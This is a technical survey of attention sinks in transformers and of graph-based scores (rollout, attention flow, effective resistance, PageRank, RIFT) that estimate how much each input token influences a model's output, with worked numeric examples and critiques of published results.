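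Suppose three tokens have states 0, 6 and 12, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. One layer turns the states into 0, 3 and 6, and the next turns them into 0, 1.5 and 3. After ten layers, the largest difference between states is about 0.01. All the states converge to the first token's state, for the same reason that the first token ends up with all the rollout weight. The residual connection counteracts this, so complete collapse occurs mainly in simplified networks.

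Barbero and colleagues study a milder problem they call over-mixing. Too many layers or too long a text makes the tokens' states too similar, and a small change to one token spreads to many others. Unlike over-squashing, which is a loss of sensitivity, over-mixing can make each state sensitive to too many other tokens.

They also prove a link to representational collapse, in which the last two states of a prompt ending in a repeated token become nearly equal. If every state lies within $\Delta/2$ of the average state, then any two states, including those last two, lie within $\Delta$ of each other. The converse is false, since two states can be close while the others differ.

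### Do sinks slow the mixing?

If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a token with a tiny value vector, it has only 10 per cent left for the other tokens. It therefore adds little to the state, which the residual connection carries to the next layer almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks for this reason. They extend the 2024 bound on sensitivity to several heads by adding up the heads' weights on each edge. Attention to the sink reduces the weights on edges between other tokens, which lowers the bound for those tokens. Larger models and longer texts allow more mixing, so they should have stronger sinks.

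The argument depends on the residual connection and the first token's small value vector. Without them, a perfect sink would mix the tokens more thoroughly than any other pattern, since every token would have the first token's value after one layer.

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, changed "greatest" to "best" in one sentence, and compared the states before and after. The states changed much more without the start token. However, they changed only one word in one text, and removing the start token may do more than remove the sink. Their own small models broke down without the token, so some of the extra change in Gemma could have occurred because the model no longer worked properly.

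For the prediction about size, they compared three models of the Llama 3.1 family:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads that give the first token over 80% of their attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The trend is in the predicted direction, but the models differ in more than depth. Gu and colleagues looked at five families of models with the 30 per cent threshold and found that larger models had more sink heads only in the Pythia family. (Nearly all heads in the Llama models pass that threshold, which leaves little room for an increase.)

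The experiment on text length is better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. Sinks became more common as the texts got longer, then levelled off, and all the models reached similar losses. This fits the over-mixing argument, but a simpler explanation could also be that longer texts contain more tokens irrelevant to a given head, so the head more often has spare attention that must go somewhere.

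### Massive activations and compression valleys

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect sinks to another pattern in the middle layers. They stack the states of all tokens into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how far the states extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

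is low if nearly everything lies along one direction. A compression valley is a run of layers with low entropy. In six models, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits in the same layers where the first token's state became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer and sinks appeared. Changes in the length of that state had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, and 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads.

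One very long state is enough to produce a valley. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states. Measured along the first token's direction, the states have a total squared extent of at least $M$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M$ and $p_1 \ge M/(M+R)$. If the first state is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, $p_1$ is at least 0.999. (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' own bound is slightly tighter.)

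But the entropy then depends almost entirely on one token, and the other 999 states could be as varied as before, so a compression valley is weak evidence that the model has discarded information about the prompt. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's states, accuracy was highest between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the model, where the valley is.

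They also removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token in Llama 3 8B. The start token's state then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' states, the valley disappeared, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85 per cent to zero. They propose three phases, in which tokens mix broadly in the first fifth of the layers, sinks limit mixing in the middle layers, and many heads attend to particular nearby positions in the last 15 per cent.

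### Other ways to switch off a head

If heads use the first token as a sink in order to do nothing, they shouldn't need it when they have another way to do nothing. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. In the trained model, 73 per cent of the heads used this key as their sink and none used the first token, with no loss of accuracy. When they gave the extra key a long value vector, the sink moved back to the first token.

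Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the entries of the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the state of the token doing the reading. They trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
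|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 |
| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 |

The sink remained almost unchanged with a gate that can't go below 0.5 and so can't switch a head off. Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a clear sink, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. The intervention on Llama shows only that massive activations produce the sinks in Llama.

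Barbero and colleagues call sinks necessary for learning to use long texts, but results from Qiu and colleagues contradict this. After they extended two smaller models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 59 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 32. However, the average gate value of 0.12 suggests that the gated heads also contribute little most of the time, so the need to limit a head's output may well be real. Gating also creates a problem for graph scores, because a gated model's attention matrix shows the weight on ordinary tokens but not the gate that then suppresses their contribution. Rollout would therefore overstate the mixing between tokens.

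### Why eigenvalues mislead

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For such a matrix, the eigenvalues determine how fast differences between tokens shrink from the first layer on. Causal attention matrices are generally not normal, so their eigenvalues determine this rate only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

Take four tokens with states $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If the first token attends to itself and every other token attends to its predecessor, the states become $a, a, b, c$ after one layer, $a, a, a, b$ after two, and all equal after three. If every token attends to the first, the states are all equal after one layer. Both attention matrices have the eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0, which suggest that all differences vanish after one layer, although the first matrix takes three.

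Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Li used the Kreiss constant,

$$K(A) = \sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\|(zI-A)^{-1}\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can lengthen a vector. The constant indicates how large the powers of $A$ become along the way, since their largest norm lies between $K$ and $enK$ for $n$ tokens.

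For a causal attention matrix $A$, the raw constant $K$ gives no information about training. The powers of $A$ approach $P$, the matrix in which every token attends only to token 1. $P$ turns the vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which has length 1, into a column of $n$ ones, which has length $\sqrt n$. Li proves that $K$ is therefore at least $\sqrt n$. In the measurements, $K$ always equaled $\sqrt n$, which is 11.314 for texts of 128 tokens.

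Li therefore subtracts $P$. This can be done layer by layer, because multiplying $P$ by a causal attention matrix on either side gives $P$ again:

$$A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(1)} - P = (A^{(L)}-P)\cdots(A^{(1)}-P)$$

The remainder describes the differences between tokens. Li compared the Kreiss constant of each head's remainder with that of copies whose weights were randomly shuffled within each row. For whole models, Li averaged the heads in each layer and compared the differences left after all the layers with the product of the layers' largest remaining eigenvalues.

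| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Heads below their shuffled copies | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
| Heads above their shuffled copies | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| Differences that survive all layers | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Eigenvalue prediction | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻³³ |
| Actual divided by predicted | 3 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10⁶ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| The same ratio for shuffled copies | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

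Most heads have lower constants than their shuffled copies, and Li calls sinks "transient dampers". The matrix of a strong sink head is close to $P$, so subtracting $P$ leaves almost nothing. Heads that attend to the previous token tend to have higher constants. Induction heads mostly attend to the first token in ordinary text, but their constants roughly double when a sequence repeats and there is an earlier match to attend to.

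A damping head erases the differences between tokens in Li's matrices, which leave out the residual connection and the value vectors. With both included, the same head would leave those differences almost untouched, so damping need not contradict the claim that sinks slow mixing.

The eigenvalue errors are also smaller in a more realistic setting, with half of the weight on the residual connection. In GPT-2, the surviving differences are then 0.41, and the eigenvalue prediction is too low by a factor of about 300 instead of 29 million. The error also occurs in shuffled matrices, although Li's abstract says it does not. For Llama's shuffled copies, the prediction is too high by seven orders of magnitude, so training most clearly changes the direction of the error.

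Li then held three entries of every state in Llama, those with the massive activations, at zero or at a typical value. Attention to the first token fell from 68 to 5 per cent, and the typical Kreiss constant after subtraction rose from 1.4 to 7.4. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the same intervention removed neither the sink nor the damping, so those models must produce their sinks in some other way. The test used only eight texts, and the intervention badly damaged all three models. Llama's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, while holding three random entries fixed raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model.

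Li tried to predict each head's importance, measured by the damage from removing it. Eigenvalues, Kreiss constants and the amount of attention on the first token all failed to predict it in all three models. This negative result matters for the whole graph approach. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to other heads, which no summary of a single attention matrix can capture.

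### Does the mask force sinks?

Chowdhury's theory of untrained networks explains why the first token has a large rollout weight and gradient, but not why it would get a large attention weight. His model starts with attention spread evenly, so no head has a sink. He nevertheless says the theory gives the true origin of attention sinks, arguing that geometry makes them inevitable before training, which then makes use of them.

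The evidence that models learn sinks is strong. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. When every training text had the same fixed token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. Sinks also depended on softmax, which forces each token to distribute 100 per cent of its attention. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently, the share of sink heads in a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 45 to 2.5 per cent. The loss was only slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07), and the causal mask was the same.

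The mask still helps determine where the sink forms. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token placed near the start of the training texts also took over the sink, but when it was placed at about the 16th position or later, the first token kept the sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines an image generator, which doesn't produce its output one token at a time. The generator's strongest sink was in the first position less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

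Mamba complicates the explanation based on softmax. This language model design has no softmax attention and instead carries information forward in a running state. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reconstructs an attention-like matrix from Mamba's computations and finds that the first token receives the largest share, which grows in later layers. These scores may not be comparable with attention weights, since the paper had to adapt the usual sink measure to Mamba's structure.

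Graph transformers, which apply attention to graphs such as molecules, offer another comparison because they have no first token. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, studied a graph transformer called GRIT on molecules with about 23 atoms. In the layer with the most sinks, only 9 per cent of heads shared a sink atom, compared with at least 95 per cent sharing a sink token in small language models on texts of the same length.

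Symmetry can prevent a sink, because a model that can't distinguish eight identical atoms in a ring must give each one eighth of the attention. But few atoms in real molecules are interchangeable, and the limits set by the graph ruled out a sink in at most 5 per cent of heads. The scoring function mattered far more. Replacing GRIT's score with a dot product raised the share of heads with a common sink from 9 to 68 per cent on the same molecules. A dot product grows with the length of the attended node's state, while GRIT's score levels off. When Bismuth doubled the length of one atom's state, that atom became a sink in up to 39 per cent of heads with the dot product and in at most 0.2 per cent with GRIT's score.

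The replacement also made the model much less accurate, so Bismuth compared two versions with equal accuracy, both without information about the molecule's bonds. The dot-product version still had more shared sinks, 53 per cent against 21 per cent. Bismuth concludes that sinks are a property of dot-product attention and not of transformers in general, but it tested only one alternative score, on molecules, in ten-layer networks.

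Bismuth also removed all attention to the most-attended atom. In the dot-product models, this caused 1.0 to 1.2 times as much error as removing all attention to a random atom. In GRIT, it caused about twice as much error as the random removal, with wide uncertainty. A large attention weight was thus a better sign of influence in GRIT, which rarely forms sinks.

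## How is a token's influence computed from attention weights?

One attention matrix covers only one layer, and its largest weights often go to an attention sink. Graph scores therefore combine the weights from all layers into one number for each input token. This number depends on the strength of each edge and on the rule for adding up the routes.

### Three rules for the same graph

Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each edge as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from its starting state to the last token's final state. Every node in between must pass on exactly what it receives, and no pipe may carry more than its capacity, so the smallest weight on a route limits the flow along it.

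Jin and colleagues also computed effective resistance, with each edge as a wire whose conductance is its weight. The resistance between token $s$ and the last token's final state is

$$R_{\text{eff}}(s) = \min_f \sum_e \frac{f_e^2}{c_e}$$

where $c_e$ is the weight of edge $e$ and $f$ is any way of sending one unit of current between the two nodes. The token's score is $1/R_{\text{eff}}$, so a low resistance gives a high score. Current may flow only towards later layers. In an ordinary circuit, it could also run from position 2 after the first layer back down to token 2's starting state and up again to position 3, a detour that information in a transformer can't take.

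The table applies the three rules to the three-token graph with two layers and half of each token's weight on the residual connection.

| Route | Edge weights | Rollout (product) | Flow (smaller weight) | Conductance of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 3 | 1 and 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 1/4 and 1/6 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 1 → 3 → 3 | 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
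| 2 → 2 → 3 | 3/4 and 1/6 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| 2 → 3 → 3 | 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| 3 → 3 → 3 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The first route, for example, has a resistance of 1 + 6 = 7 and so a conductance of 1/7. No two routes from the same token share an edge here, so each token's score is the sum over its routes:

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
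| Rollout | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| Attention flow | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Inverse of effective resistance | 0.376 | 0.270 | 0.333 |

Rollout and attention flow rank token 3 first, while effective resistance ranks token 1 first. The conductance of a two-edge route equals the product of its weights divided by their sum, so weak routes count for more than in rollout. Token 1's three weak routes together outweigh token 3's single strong one.

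The scores also mean different things. Rollout gives each token's share of a fixed total, so the shares add up to 1. Attention flow gives the most that could arrive from each token if no other token used the graph, and here the three values add up to 3/2. All three scores depend on the assumption that half of the weight stays on each token, which Herasimchyk and colleagues replace with proportions measured in each layer.

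Rollout, attention flow and effective resistance require very different amounts of computation. For $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, Abnar and Zuidema report that computation is proportional to $Ln^2$ for rollout and $L^2n^4$ for attention flow. Doubling the length of a prompt therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for attention flow. On Wikipedia paragraphs, Jin and colleagues needed 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for rollout, about 56 seconds for effective resistance and about 73 seconds for attention flow. The last two require a separate optimisation for every input token.

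### More layers favour early tokens

With more layers, routes from the same token begin to share edges, so their flows no longer simply add up. But there is a simple upper limit. Flow from token $s$ can never reach a position before $s$, so it must enter the last token's final state from position $s$ or a later one. If $r_{tj}$ is the weight of the last layer's edge from position $j$ to the last position $t$, the flow is at most

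$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} r_{tj}$$

For token 1, this sum covers the whole row and equals 1. It gets smaller with each later token, regardless of the text. In the three-token example, the limits are 1, 5/6 and 2/3. Only token 3 reaches its limit with two layers, but all three tokens do with five layers of the same matrix, and attention flow then ranks them from earliest to latest.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. In one 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, attention flow equalled this limit exactly. Across their three Qwen3 models, it ranked the scored tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. A score that depends only on the last layer's weights and the order of the tokens leaves out the lower layers, which attention flow was meant to trace.

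When every edge has the same weight $c$, attention flow from token $s$ is provably $c(t-s+1)$, which grows in proportion to the token's distance from the end of the prompt. The inverse of effective resistance is also proven to lie between $1/L$ of that value and the value itself.

### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods only on models without a causal mask. They warned that both scores would favour early tokens in decoders and advised normalising them by the number of tokens that each position can attend to. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, set out a condition for such a correction. If every edge has the same capacity $c$, every token should get a score of $c$. Since the flow in this case is $c(t-s+1)$, the correction that meets the condition is to divide by $t-s+1$, the number of positions from the token to the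 end. (The divisor printed in the paper simplifies to a number that is the same for every source token, so it can't meet the condition or change the ranking.)

In the two-layer example, dividing by 3, 2 and 1 turns the flows of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 into 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. With five layers, the results are 1/3, 5/12 and 2/3, which rank the tokens from latest to earliest, so the correction has replaced a bias toward early positions with a bias toward late ones. Real attention weights are not all equal, and half of the last token's weight stays on that token. Once the flow reaches its upper limit, the corrected score is the average of the last layer's weights from position $s$ to the end.

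Metzger and colleagues applied their software to GPT-2 with the prompt "My name is John, my profession is". The flow from "profession" rose sharply when the model predicted "doctor". But in GPT-2 and a related chatbot, the first token contributed most to the flow regardless of the input. They suggest that the chatbot learned to favour the first token because its training data came from Reddit, where many conversations are very short. A simpler explanation is that the upper limit on flow is highest for the first token in any causal model.

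### One flow for all the tokens

Attention flow treats each token separately. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) instead sends flow from all input tokens at once, so the tokens must share the available capacity. A token's score is the amount it contributes to the largest possible total flow.

That amount is often not unique. In the two-layer example, the total flow into the last token's final state is 1. Position 2 can pass on 1/6 after the first layer, and this can come from token 1, token 2 or both. Position 3 can pass on 2/3, also from several possible sources. Depending on which sources are used, token 1 contributes from 1/6 to 1/2, token 2 from 0 to 1/3, and token 3 from 1/3 to 2/3. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solved the problem on two versions of the same graph, one with all the edges reversed. The total flow was the same, but the individual flows differed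 for every combination of prompt length and depth they tried.

To get a unique answer, they add a penalty to the optimisation, known as a log barrier:

$$\min_f\; -F(f) \;-\; \mu\sum_e \left[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the total flow, $u_e$ is the capacity of edge $e$ and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as an edge's flow approaches zero or its full capacity, which pushes the solution away from these extremes. With a very small $\mu$ and the penalty applied only to edges between tokens, the contributions in the example are about 0.33, 0.19 and 0.48. The penalty makes the scores reproducible, but it also determines how credit is divided among the tokens, and nothing in the model shows that this division is the right one.

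The method can also set each capacity to the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight, or to the weight multiplied by that gradient. Both versions set negative values to zero and then average over the heads. Unlike attention weights, gradients depend on which output the user asks about. But setting negative values to zero hides tokens that count against the answer. Both versions also need a backward pass, so they aren't strictly graph scores. For a ten-word sentence, the calculation took 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout.

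### Are these scores Shapley values?

Shapley values, from game theory, divide a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. They have attractive properties, such as giving equal credit to players who always add the same amount. According to Metzger and colleagues, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed in 2021 that attention flows are Shapley values because blocking the flow through one token doesn't affect the flow through others in its layer.

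Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that attention flows are Shapley values. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone delivers 0.5, but both together still deliver 0.5, so whichever joins second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each token a Shapley value of 0.25, not the 0.5 it delivers alone. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that the flows, unlike Shapley values, are not unique.

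Both papers then present their scores as Shapley values by defining the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of the tokens' individual scores. Each token then adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens join the group, so any list of numbers would qualify as Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues themselves call the correspondence trivial. The result concerns a game about flow and doesn't show how much the model's output would change if a token were removed.

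### More faithful edges

Attention weights don't account for the value and output matrices, which turn token $j$'s state into the vector $f(x_j)$ that the head passes on. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring an edge's strength by the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. Under this measure, attention sinks with short value vectors get weak edges.

Length ignores direction, though, and a long vector may mostly cancel against others. A method from 2022 by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-Wise Token-to-Token Interactions), takes this into account. It writes a token's new state as a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, with one vector for each token it reads and one for the residual connection. It then measures how close each vector is to the sum. As Ferrando and Voita state the formula,

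$$\text{proximity}(z_k, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_k - y\|_1,\; 0\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives the share of each edge. For instance, suppose three contributions add up to $y = (2, 1)$:

| Contribution | Vector | Share by length | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | (3, 0) | 60% | 50% |
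| Token 1 | (0, 1) | 20% | 50% |
| Token 2 | (−1, 0) | 20% | 0% |

ALTI assigns token 1 a higher score because only token 1 contributes to the second entry of the sum. It assigns token 2 a score of zero because token 2's vector points away from the sum, even though removing token 2 would change the sum to (3, 1). ALTI therefore misses tokens that matter because they suppress something.

ALTI and vector lengths describe how states form, regardless of whether those states affect the answer. Relevance propagation instead starts with the output's score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing each node's relevance among its inputs by fixed rules. Chefer and colleagues extended the technique to all parts of a transformer in 2021, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht note that it depends on specific rules, which makes it harder to apply to other designs.

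Better edge weights don't help much if the rule for combining them responds mainly to the number of paths between tokens. Jin and colleagues built a graph whose edge weights measure how sensitive each token's state after a layer is to every token's state before that layer. They computed effective resistance on this graph, then replaced every edge weight with the same constant. The token rankings before and after this change had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 in two models, so the edge weights had almost no effect on which tokens ranked highest.

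### Keeping only the important edges

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes use ALTI's shares to show the part of the graph behind one prediction, rather than to score every input token. The procedure starts at the last token's final state and works down, keeping only the edges whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.04. Each head has its own edges, so the result also shows which heads took part.

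Ferrando and Voita compared these routes with earlier findings on GPT-2. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers had identified the heads that matter for this task by activation patching, which replaces internal states with those from a contrasting sentence. The routes contained largely the same heads, plus several that were active for almost any sentence. These general heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for sentences with three different names.

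The choice of contrast can change which heads appear important. In another task, GPT-2 had to complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier work used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast, but the routes for those sentences contained the same heads as the routes for the original sentences, perhaps because the model still had to choose a larger number. When the contrast year ended in 00 instead, the heads associated with "greater than" became less important.

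In Llama 2 7B, the most important heads in a layer were often those that attend to the previous token or join the pieces of a split word. Ferrando and Voita identified both types using ALTI contributions rather than attention weights. Other heads mattered only for particular kinds of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary web text, and different heads mattered for code and for languages other than English.

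The states of one unusual group of 826 tokens passed through most layers almost unchanged along the residual connection. In 823 cases, the token was the first full stop in a text. Later tokens attended to these full stops as they did to the start token, even in "St. Thomas", where the full stop doesn't end a sentence. This suggests that a full stop can also serve as an attention sink.

Each share in a route measures an edge's contribution to the next node, not to the final answer, so an edge can pass the threshold by carrying information that later layers ignore. The procedure can also remove several edges that each have a low share but may matter together.

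### PageRank on attention

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, follows a random surfer who clicks links and occasionally jumps to another page. Pages where the surfer spends more time rank higher. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a single attention matrix in image models. Its random walk uses the same matrix at every step, whereas rollout moves to a different layer each time. A token's score, called TokenRank, is the share of time the walk spends on that token in the long run.

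Under a causal mask, the plain version of this score is useless, because every walk ends up at the first token, just as the rollout walk does in a very deep attention-only network. The jumps in PageRank solve the problem. If the surfer follows an edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps according to a chosen distribution $u$, the scores $\pi$ satisfy

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,\pi A$$

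If every jump in the three-token example returns to the last token, and $A$ is the matrix of even attention without a residual connection, then tokens 1, 2 and 3 get 27, 13 and 60 per cent with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 78, 8 and 14 per cent with $\alpha = 0.9$. The choice of $\alpha$ determines which token ranks highest, much as depth does in rollout. But a model has a fixed number of layers, and nothing in it corresponds to $\alpha$. Models also don't apply one layer's attention repeatedly, so these walks don't follow routes that information takes.

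A score can still be useful without representing real routes. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, and Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use PageRank to decide which ones to delete to save memory. PageRank's jumps favour recent tokens, and the method multiplies each token's score by the length of its value vector. It always keeps attention sinks, whose short value vectors would otherwise give them low scores.

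One version of the method connects two tokens if the same recent tokens attend to both. If $A$ contains the attention that recent tokens give to all stored tokens, the connection strengths are the entries of $A^\top A$. This matrix is symmetric, and a random walk on a connected symmetric graph spends time at each node in proportion to the total strength of its edges, which here equals the attention the token receives. Without jumps, the walk would therefore eventually rank tokens the same way as adding up the attention each token receives, so any benefit must come from the jumps and from stopping after a few steps.

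The gains are modest. With 90 per cent of the stored tokens deleted, the better version averaged 36.9 points on a set of long-text tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. The best of five other methods averaged 35.8, and the model averaged 45.4 with nothing deleted. With Gemma 3 12B, a method based on direct attention scored higher than the better version, 38.4 points to 37.6.

### Ranking the nodes inside a model

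*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies PageRank and in-degree, the number of edges that enter a node, to a graph whose edges come from circuit tracing. It uses this graph because in-degree would be uninformative on an ordinary attention graph, where token $i$ always has $i$ incoming edges per layer. The method replaces each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a simpler network that represents a state with a small number of active features, and computes how much each feature contributes to the next token's logit.

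The method starts from the final answer and traces each generated token back to the tokens that contributed to it. It then merges the resulting graphs for many questions into one, in which each node is a token in a particular layer, such as "the" in layer 20. Tracing one answer takes between half an hour and three hours on a high-end graphics processor, which is far too slow for routine use.

Spaces, full stops and "the" ranked high on both measures. To test the rankings, Dai and colleagues set individual nodes to zero while the model generated text. Zeroing "the" in layer 20 made one answer switch from English to Chinese mid-sentence. Zeroing the full stop in layer 25 changed another answer from a wrong total of 19 crayons to the correct 17. In Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, zeroing one of the ten nodes with the highest PageRank changed the meaning of the output 58 per cent of the time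 on average, compared with 38 per cent for the next ten. The two rates were much closer in Llama 3.1 8B, at 28 and 25 per cent.

These interventions show that the nodes matter, but they don't show that the nodes matter because of their place in the graph. Spaces and full stops occur throughout a text, so muting one of these nodes erases states at many positions, while muting a rare word erases only a few. Ranking nodes by frequency alone might select many of the same ones.

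## Do graph scores predict what happens when a token is changed?

Muting a few highly ranked nodes shows that those nodes matter, but testing whether a score ranks tokens correctly requires the same measurement for low-scoring tokens. Jin and colleagues ran such a test on whole prompts. They replaced a dozen input tokens one at a time, reran the model after each replacement and recorded how much the answer changed. They then compared the sizes of these changes with the scores that rollout, attention flow and other methods gave the same tokens. Replacing a token also changes the queries and keys, so the test includes effects that a graph with fixed attention weights leaves out.

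### The replacement test

Most of the prompts were lookup tasks. They contained records such as "river: M" along with unrelated prose, and the model had to give the letter for one of the keys. In a two-step version, the key led to another word, which led to the letter. In a third version, each key had two conflicting letters and the model had to return the first. Jin and colleagues also used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a single word from the paragraph.

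They scored 12 tokens per prompt, including tokens that lead to the answer, similar tokens that don't, and filler words. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between scores and effects. This compares the tokens' ranking by score with their ranking by effect, and is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The effect of a replacement also depends on the new token, so changing "M" to "Q" may move the answer further than changing it to "T". Jin and colleagues therefore replaced every token twice, with different random substitutes, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. Within a prompt, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. These correlations are a reference for judging a score's accuracy. If one replacement predicts another with a correlation of 0.65, a score that reaches 0.62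 without any experiment is nearly as accurate as a single replacement.

A score could exceed this reference, though, because the second replacement has random variation of its own. If the random variation in the two replacements is independent, a perfect score would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.65} = 0.81$ with a single replacement. Jin and colleagues estimate that its correlation with the average of two would be 0.86 to 0.91.

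### The path of least resistance

In exploratory tests, Jin and colleagues found that the resistance of the single best route predicted influence. Effective resistance, which is calculated with current spreading over all routes, did not, although they had first expected it to. They named the resulting score RIFT, for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers.

RIFT uses the same graph as rollout with half of the weight on the residual connection. The conductance $c_\ell(i,j)$ of an edge in layer $\ell$ is its weight in that graph, and its resistance is $1/c_\ell(i,j)$. A route $P$ from token $s$ to the last token $t$ passes through positions $s = j_0 \le j_1 \le \dots \le j_L = t$, and the resistances along it add up:

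$$R(P) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell(j_\ell, j_{\ell-1})}, \qquad \mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P R(P)}$$

A single weak edge can ruin a route, since a conductance of 0.01 adds 100 to the total.

There are far too many routes to check one by one, but a method called dynamic programming finds the best one by working backwards from the answer. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the lowest resistance from position $j$ after layer $\ell$ to the last token's final state. At the top layer, $B_L$ is 0 for the last token and infinite for all the others. Each layer below then follows from the one above it:

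$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right]$$

The best route from $j$ is one edge to some position $i$ followed by the best route from $i$, which the algorithm has already computed. One pass down the layers gives the exact score of every token. For $T$ tokens, the computation grows in proportion to $LT^2$, as it does for rollout.

In the three-token graph with even attention, the edge weights 1, 1/4, 3/4, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 become resistances of 1, 4, 4/3, 6, 6 and 3/2. With two layers, the algorithm first finds the resistance from each position after layer 1 to the end, which is 6, 6 and 3/2. It then adds the first layer:

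| Input token | Resistance by position after layer 1 | Lowest | RIFT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 1: 1 + 6 = 7; position 2: 4 + 6 = 10; position 3: 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | Position 2: 1.33 + 6 = 7.33; position 3: 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 7.33 | 0.136 |
| 3 | Position 3: 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 3 | 0.333 |

RIFT ranks token 3 first, whereas effective resistance ranked token 1 first.

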